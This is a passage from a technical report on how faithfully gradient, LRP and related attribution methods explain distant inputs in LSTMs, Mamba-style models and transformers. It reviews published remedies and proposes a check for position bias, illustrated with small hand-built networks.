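Because the method alters only the current frame, it can't show which past frames the agent remembers. This also makes the map of the current frame harder to interpret. In Pong, the map showed the agent attending to its own paddle and hardly at all to the approaching ball. Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move predictably, so the agent needs little information from each frame. But the LSTM may already have stored the ball's path from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball in one frame would have little effect even if the agent depended on the ball. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would test this.

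They also ran a preliminary test of memory by shrinking the LSTM's cell state by 1%. In Pong and Breakout, this changed the agent's preferences most just before the ball reached the paddle. They caution that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. A change this small could also fail to reveal a latched memory, and the test doesn't identify which observations the agent had stored.

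People easily read intentions into saliency maps of game-playing agents. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collects such interpretations from published research, for example that Ms. Pac-Man moves towards a pellet because the map highlights it. Researchers studying Seaquest were more careful, running their agent several times and confirming that it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions. This tested a prediction about the agent's behaviour, but it didn't show which past frames led to a particular move.

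### Recommendation and search

Recommendation systems predict a user's next choice from a long list of earlier ones, so the same question about old inputs arises. *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation* (Pandey, Katariya and colleagues, 2026) compared ten explanation methods on histories of 100 to 1,000 video views or 200 film ratings, but none of the networks it tested is recurrent. It applied integrated gradients only to a convolutional network that averages over all steps, and this averaging gives the gradient a short path to every part of the history. It used only attention-based methods to explain the transformers.

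To test the scores, they trained a second copy of each network on histories with 5% of the entries blanked out. They then removed entries in groups, from the highest-scoring to the lowest, and correlated each group's average score with the second network's prediction, where −1 is a perfect result. Integrated gradients gave correlations between −0.91 and −0.97, while random scores gave correlations near zero. Training on blanks makes the altered histories resemble the second network's training data, but the test measures what that network uses rather than what the original network uses.

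On the video data, integrated gradients were spread evenly over the history, while on the film data they rose sharply for the most recent ratings. Pandey and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the task and not a bias towards recent items. The even spread on the video data supports this, since it shows that the method doesn't always favour recent items. The film result needs another comparison, because if recent ratings matter most on average, ranking entries purely by recency could also score well. Including that ranking as a baseline, like the last-word baseline of Poerner and colleagues, would show how well.

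Search engines have a related problem when the passage that answers a query lies deep inside a document. *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests ten models, all transformers that turn queries and documents into vectors and compare them. Most found documents more easily when the relevant passage came early, but NV-Embed-v2 did better when the passage came late.

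Zeng and colleagues computed the gradient of the similarity score for two models, using 3,131 pairs of queries and long documents. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which favours early passages, the gradient peaked at the beginning and fell steeply. For NV-Embed-v2, it was low over the first fifth of the document and rose from the middle to the end. In both cases, the direction of the position bias matched that in the model's retrieval performance, which they had measured without gradients. This is a better check than domain knowledge because it concerns the model's own behaviour, though with only two models the match could be a coincidence.

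The relevant passage was near the middle of every document in this analysis, yet neither gradient curve peaked there. The models may have made little use of the passage, or they may have used it without producing a large gradient there. Zeng and colleagues call their analysis correlational and leave for future work any tests that remove or move words. Replacing the middle passage with unrelated text and measuring the change in similarity would show which explanation is right.

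## Remedies and what each one repairs

Several proposed remedies change the network's architecture or weights so that its saliency maps fade less. The new network's map may be accurate, but it can't show what the original network used. A hydrologist who doubts the saliency map of a trained LSTM therefore still needs a better explanation of that LSTM. Replacing the LSTM may still be the right choice if it never learned to use its early inputs, because no explanation method can fix that.

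### Attention over the inputs

Input-cell attention, which Ismail and colleagues proposed in 2019, changes the architecture. At step $t$, the modified LSTM receives a summary of all the inputs so far instead of only the current input $x_t$. If $X_t$ is the matrix with one row for each of these inputs, then

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_t X_t$$

Each of the $r$ rows of $A_t$ contains weights over the $t$ steps that add up to 1, so $M_t$ contains $r$ weighted averages of the inputs. In the experiments, Ismail and colleagues averaged these into a single vector $m_t$, which replaces $x_t$ in the LSTM equations. The last step therefore receives a summary of the whole sequence, and the gradient can reach the first input without passing through any Jacobians between hidden states.

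The new network classified the early, middle and late blocks of planted signal with 100% accuracy. The overlap scores of its maps were 0.103, 0.124 and 0.110, compared with 0.000, 0.000 and 0.019 for the ordinary LSTM. The distance measure is more informative, with values below 1 when most of the saliency falls inside the block:

| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
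| LSTM | 1.006 | 1.003 | 0.985 |
| Input-cell attention | 0.914 | 0.891 | 0.903 |
| Input-cell attention and max pooling | 0.931 | 0.990 | 1.002 |
| Input-cell attention and mean pooling | 0.904 | 0.982 | 1.010 |
| Input-cell attention and attention over hidden states | 0.878 | 0.994 | 0.995 |

With input-cell attention alone, the distances hardly depend on position. For the early block, though, much of the improvement comes from the network learning to use that block, which the ordinary LSTM had barely done.

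A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Ismail and colleagues objected that the method is only an attention layer followed by an ordinary LSTM. The reviewer argued that the LSTM's own gradient still vanishes and that the better saliency maps come from the attention in the last few steps, which ignores most of the order of the data.

The equations support this objection. An input's attention weight depends on its values and on the other inputs, but not on its position, so shuffling the sequence leaves the last summary $m_T$ unchanged. The early block covers 30 of the 100 steps, so with equal weights each informative feature of $m_T$ has a mean of +0.3 or −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The sign of one such feature gives the right class 99.9% of the time. A network with no memory could therefore solve the task from its last step, though this doesn't prove that the trained network did so. When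 the block's location varied between samples, the network with input-cell attention reached only 77.6% accuracy, while LSTMs with max pooling, mean pooling or attention over hidden states all reached 100%.

Ismail and colleagues answered the objection by testing the middle block with attention applied only at the last ten steps. Saliency lasted longer than in the ordinary LSTM but still faded, and they concluded that every step needs attention. The reviewer wasn't persuaded, arguing that the sudden change from raw inputs to summaries might have disrupted the LSTM and that a network with attention but no LSTM would be a better test. A second reviewer had asked for the same comparison, but the published paper doesn't include it.

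The experiment is also puzzling, because a summary of all 100 inputs at the last step should give each input a direct path. The saliency would fade if the last ten steps could attend only to each other, or if the trained attention gave early inputs almost no weight, but in either case the result wouldn't answer the reviewer's objection. One could test that objection by setting the trained network's hidden and cell states to zero just before the last step and leaving $m_T$ unchanged. If the predictions stayed the same, the LSTM's memory wouldn't be contributing to them.

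### Pooling

Pooling helped Maini and colleagues' networks use the middle of a text, but like input-cell attention, it can't be used to explain a network trained without it. It also didn't always produce a good saliency map in the block experiments.

Combining pooling with input-cell attention produced a new bias, towards early inputs. In the last three rows of the table, the maps are much better for the early block than for the late one, although every one of these networks classified at least 98% of the samples correctly. The likely reason is that the first input enters all 100 summaries while the last enters only one. Suppose that attention weights all inputs equally, the LSTM simply passes each summary on, and the network averages the results. The weight of the input at step $t$ is then

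$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=t}^{T}\frac{1}{s}$$

At steps 15, 50 and 85, near the middles of the three blocks, these weights are in the ratio 1.94 to 0.71 to 0.17. Early inputs have more influence in this simplified network, so a map that favours them is faithful. The trained networks may have had the same position bias, and replacing inputs at each position would show whether they did.

### Training the network to have cleaner gradients

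Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the architecture and changed the training. For each batch of samples, their procedure

1. computes the gradient of the output with respect to every input;
2. replaces the share $k$ of the inputs with the lowest gradients, using random values for time series, to make an altered sample $\tilde X$;
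3. adjusts the weights to reduce the usual classification loss and the difference between the predictions for $X$ and $\tilde X$.

The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X), y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde X)\big)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. They used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. The procedure doubles the memory needed, and for one image network it increased the training time from about 47 minutes to 2 hours and 35 minutes.

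Training that penalises a network for changing its answer when low-gradient inputs are replaced can make the gradient more faithful by changing what the network uses. If an LSTM has latched its first input, the gradient there is close to zero, so the procedure replaces that input. The network could then learn to ignore the input, which would make the low score correct. One would therefore expect the training to strengthen a bias towards late inputs.

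Ismail and colleagues found the opposite when they repeated the block experiment. With ordinary training, the saliency maps' precision and recall for the planted block were higher when the block came later in the sequence. With saliency-guided training, the LSTM's maps identified the block about equally well at every position. However, they did not report accuracy for this experiment. If the ordinary LSTM failed to learn the early block, as it had in 2019, then its map correctly showed that it did not use the block, and saliency-guided training helped the network learn the task.

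The unexpected direction might come from how the procedure ranks inputs, though this is only a guess about how the experiment worked. The text describes masking unimportant inputs, but the printed formula sorts signed gradients, which would put the inputs with the most negative gradients first. In a network with fading gradients, those inputs are mostly at late steps, so masking them would push the network to rely less on the end of the sequence.

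They did report accuracies for the ten data sets from their earlier benchmark, and every network in the table below classified at least 99% of the test samples correctly on each one. The figures are the area under the precision curve minus that of a random ranking, averaged over the data sets:

| Network | Gradient, ordinary training | Gradient, guided training | Integrated gradients, ordinary training | Integrated gradients, guided training |
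|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113 | −0.119 | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 | 0.118 | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Convolutional sequence network | 0.106 | 0.168 | 0.233 | 0.291 |

Guided training helped the other two networks but left the LSTM's plain gradient worse than random. On the large middle block, the gradient scored 0.280 below random with either kind of training. Signal makes up 36% of the inputs there, so a random ranking should have a precision of around 0.36, and most of the LSTM's saliency must have fallen on noise. This agrees with the 2019 result, in which saliency missed the middle block. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that guided training removes the time bias, unless the repeated block experiment used a different saliency method.

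On film reviews averaging 774 words, guided training improved both removal scores for a BiLSTM's gradients. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240, and sufficiency, where lower is better, fell from 0.042 to 0.013. The sufficiency result is unsurprising because the training rewarded the network for keeping its prediction the same when 60% of the words were masked.

### Rescaling the map of an existing network

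Temporal saliency rescaling leaves the network alone. Ismail and colleagues designed it for the time-series benchmark, where saliency maps often found the right steps but the wrong features. The method sets all the features at step $t$ to zero, recomputes the saliency map $R$ and adds up how much every entry has changed:

$$\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum_{i,s} \big| R_{i,s}(X) - R_{i,s}(X \text{ with step } t \text{ set to zero}) \big|$$

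For steps where this change exceeds a threshold, it does the same for each feature in turn. The final score is the step's change multiplied by the feature's change.

With $T$ steps and $N$ features, this takes $T + T(1-\alpha)N$ saliency maps, where $\alpha$ is the share of steps skipped because they fall below the threshold. For a grid of 50 steps by 50 features, that is 2,550 maps if no steps are skipped and 300 if 90% are. Scoring the steps and features separately takes only 100 maps. But this version always multiplies one score per step by one score per feature, so it can't follow a signal that moves between features.

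In a convolutional sequence network, rescaling the plain gradient raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.331 to 0.399 on the middle block and from 0.225 to 0.335 on the moving block. Ismail and colleagues also show clearer maps for recurrent networks, but the gains above were not measured on an LSTM.

In the latch from earlier in the report, rescaling correctly gives all the credit to the first input, which is the one the latch stores. The latch has a weight of 2, and its first input of +1 is followed by twenty zeros. Setting the first input to zero leaves the neuron on the border between its two stable states, where the gradient doubles at every step, so the sum of the saliency map rises from about 0.1 to 2,097,151. Setting any other input to zero changes nothing because it is already zero.

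But this success depends on using zero as the replacement. Replacing +1 with −1 reverses the sign of the final output but leaves every derivative the same, because the slope of tanh is symmetrical about zero. The two saliency maps are therefore identical, even though the output changes by 1.915. Measuring the change in output directly avoids this problem and takes less computation.

### LRP rules for gates

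LRP also explains the trained network as it is. When inputs are summed, a common rule divides the score among them in proportion to what each adds. A gate is harder to handle because it multiplies a signal, and LRP has to divide the product's score between the gate and the signal. The variant that did best on arithmetic assigns the whole score to the signal.

In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras and colleagues worked out what this rule implies for a cell state that keeps a share $f$ of its old value at each step. If the cell added the value $p_t$ at step $t$, the score passed back to that value is

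$$R_t = f_T\, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{t+1}\; p_t\; c$$

where $c$ is the same for every step. LRP scores therefore fade with the product of the forget gates, just as the gradient does along the direct path. For fixed gates this fading is faithful, because the formula gives exactly the part of the stored value that is left at the end.

The LRP rule repairs saturation of the signal. Suppose the cell stores $\tanh(3)$, which is 0.995. The slope of tanh at 3 is only 0.0099, so gradient×input assigns the input 0.030, about 3% of the stored value. LRP assigns it the full 0.995.

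The coin game showed that the LRP rule that ignores the gates can't credit an input that works only by opening a gate, while variants that pass some of the score to the gate can. However, when Arras and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring words from film reviews, those variants did little better than random deletion, and the rule that ignores the gates did about as well as occlusion. On the networks built by hand, LRP failed along with the other methods. No single rule seems to work for every LSTM, so one has to test the rule on the network being studied.

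Arras and colleagues also proposed LSTMs that are easier to explain. They fixed the forget gate at 1, made every value added to the cell positive, and let the input and output gates depend only on the previous state. Such a network assigns credit evenly over time, but it can't erase anything and may need more memory cells. Their simplest version has no gates at all:

$$c_t = a\,\sigma(W x_t + b) + c_{t-1}$$

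Its final state is a sum over the inputs, so removing the effect of distance has also removed the effect of order, as it did with the attention layer.

### Masks and plausible replacements

Another group of methods changes the input and measures the effect on the output. FIT (Tonekaboni et al., 2020), an early example, compares predictions with and without an observation, using a generative model to fill in what is missing. Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) learns a mask over steps and features that marks the values needed for the prediction. WinIT (Leung et al., 2023) extends FIT to effects that appear only several steps later, which matters for any network with memory.

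Replacing values with samples from a good generative model comes close to the definition of use adopted in this report. A learned mask has a weakness that is easy to overlook. If a mask value $m_t$ between 0 and 1 mixes the real input $x_t$ with a replacement $x'_t$, gradient descent adjusts it using

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial m_t} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \tilde x_t}\cdot(x_t - x'_t), \qquad \tilde x_t = m_t x_t + (1-m_t)\,x'_t$$

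The first factor is the same gradient that vanishes in a saliency map. So the mask may hardly change at an early step, even if the network uses that step, unless the search passes through mixtures where the network responds more strongly.

Jang and colleagues point out that all three methods measure the size of an effect and not its direction. Their own method, TIMING, modifies integrated gradients. The usual path from zeros scales down the whole series at once, so the values keep their relation to each other while most of the intermediate series are unlike real data. TIMING scales down only some randomly chosen segments and keeps the rest at their real values:

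$$x_t \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(\alpha\, M\odot x + (1-M)\odot x\big)}{\partial x_t}\, d\alpha$$

Here $M$ is 1 in the chosen segments and 0 elsewhere, and the score for $x_t$ is an average over masks that include it. Drawing a new mask at each point of the path keeps the compute close to that of ordinary integrated gradients.

On hospital records, TIMING scored 0.366 on the TIMING paper's cumulative removal measure, compared with 0.342 for integrated gradients ranked by size. Each figure has a reported spread of 0.021, so the improvement is small. TIMING wouldn't help with the latch, where all the inputs after the first are already zero, because evenly spaced points along the path would still miss the jump in the output.

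### Why plain gradients fail in state-space models

Mamba models have no squashing function between one state and the next, yet their plain gradients can be very poor explanations. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces this to parts of the network where gradient×input scores stop adding up to the output.

Gradient×input can misstate an input's contribution in three places, even in a short sequence. The first is a gate that multiplies two quantities which both depend on the input. If they are $3x$ and $2x$, their product at $x = 1$ is 6, but its derivative there is 12, so gradient×input counts the contribution twice. The second is the activation function $x\,\sigma(x)$, where the overcount is smaller. At $x = 2$ the function equals 1.76 and gradient×input gives 2.18. The third is the recurrence itself, because each token also determines how much of the state the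 model keeps and how much it adds.

MambaLRP corrects all three by treating some quantities as constants during the backward pass. It fixes the factor $\sigma(x)$ in the activation function, halves the gradient at the gate, and holds the recurrence's retention, input and readout values at their values for the given text. It then computes gradient×input as usual, with about the same amount of computation. In a removal test on film reviews with the smallest Mamba model, the full method scored 1.978. Omitting the correction to the recurrence lowered the score to 0.577, a much larger drop than omitting either of the other corrections caused.

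The test removes tokens in both orders, most and least relevant first, and takes the difference between the areas under the two curves. Higher scores are better. These are the results for short biographies, which the models classified by medical occupation:

| Method | Mamba, 130 million parameters | Mamba, 1.4 billion | Mamba, 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.044 | −0.014 | −0.037 |
| Gradient×input | 0.200 | −0.634 | −1.434 |
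| Integrated gradients | 1.296 | 1.065 | 1.937 |
| MambaLRP | 3.906 | 4.234 | 7.083 |

In the two larger models, gradient×input did worse than a random ranking. The texts are short, so fading over distance is an unlikely cause.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also hid a passkey at eleven depths in documents of three lengths. When the 2.8-billion-parameter model retrieved the passkey, MambaLRP ranked its tokens among the most relevant. The model couldn't have guessed the passkey, so it must have used those tokens. Because the passkey appeared at both early and late positions, the test shows that MambaLRP can find a distant input, but not whether the input's score stays proportional to its effect. A token that acts by changing the gates could still score too low, because MambaLRP holds the gate values fixed. The word "target" in the phone books of Yarden and colleagues may be an example.

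*X-VMamba* (2025) argues that gradients are unreliable for a different reason, because they can explode or vanish in state-space models and vary greatly between runs. It proposes measuring how strongly each input can move the hidden state, weighted by how much the output depends on that state. The paper calls this measure faithful by construction. But the measure captures how much an input could move the state, which may differ from how much this particular input did, so its faithfulness needs to be tested like that of any other explanation.

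*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) computes each token's contribution directly. Once the model has processed a video, its retention values are known, and the state at the readout is a sum with one term per token. Each term is what the token added, multiplied by all the later retention values. The sum is exact within one layer, but going from there to the class score requires an approximation. In the video model they studied, one of the two scans runs backwards and ends at the classifier's readout, so the first frame is closest to the output.

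To make frames comparable, one remedy divides each frame's score by the square root of how much could have reached the readout from that position, regardless of the frame's content. This evens out the scores, but it may also hide the network's own position bias. Suppose two frames have the same content, but the state retains all of the first frame's contribution and only a quarter of the second's. With the retention values held fixed, replacing the first frame would change the state four times as much as replacing the second, yet its corrected score is only twice as high. The corrected score may be better for finding the frame where something happens, but the uncorrected score better reflects what the network used.

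Trędowicz and colleagues also point out that a token's score for a class can be low because positive and negative contributions from different layers cancel. Their method pushes such scores closer to zero. Layer contributions of +5 and −4 sum to 1, for example, but the final score is 0.012. This adjustment produces sparser maps but makes it harder to tell a cancelled input from an unused one.

*MambaLIFT* (2026) extends LRP-style scoring to image models and beats MambaLRP in a removal test. Its scores add up almost exactly to the change in output from a reference input, but the paper warns that this doesn't make them estimates of what would happen if someone changed part of the network's computation.

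### A check that separates the two biases

Whichever method one chooses, the test suggested earlier for planted tokens can be extended to check whether it treats positions fairly in a given network:

1. Choose a signal with a plausible alternative, such as the planted tokens #0 and #1, or "love" and "hate" in a film review. If several inputs carry the same information, treat them as one signal and replace them together.
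2. Place the signal at each position $p$ in many sequences and measure the network's accuracy separately for each position. Where accuracy is no better than chance, a low score is probably correct, and step 3 can confirm it.
3. At each position, swap the signal for its alternative and record the average change in the class score, $U(p)$. Use the score before the softmax, because a confident prediction can hide a change in the probabilities.
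4. Compute the average saliency of the signal at the same positions, $G(p)$, for the same class score.
5. Plot both curves, each divided by its value at the last position.

The explanation is biased if $G$ falls while $U$ stays level, but not if both curves fall together. The test should only use positions where the signal could have appeared in the training data. Otherwise, the network may fail simply because the sequence is unfamiliar.

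Two small networks show what the outcomes look like. One is the latch. The other is the linear network $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. Both receive a signal of +1 among zeros, and the alternative is −1:

| Steps before the end | Latch: change in output | Latch: saliency | Linear network: change in output | Linear network: saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.52 | 0.42 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.15 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
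| 5 | 1.91 | 0.00014 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.92 | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 1.92 | $2.9\times10^{-16}$ | 0.24 | 0.12 |

In the linear network, the change in output is always twice the saliency. In the latch, as the signal moves away from the end of the sequence, the output depends on it slightly more, but its saliency falls almost to zero.

The result also depends on the alternative value chosen for the signal, so a report of the two curves should state that value. Because the latch keeps only the sign of its input, changing the signal from 1 to 0.5, rather than to −1, makes both of its curves fall almost to zero with distance.
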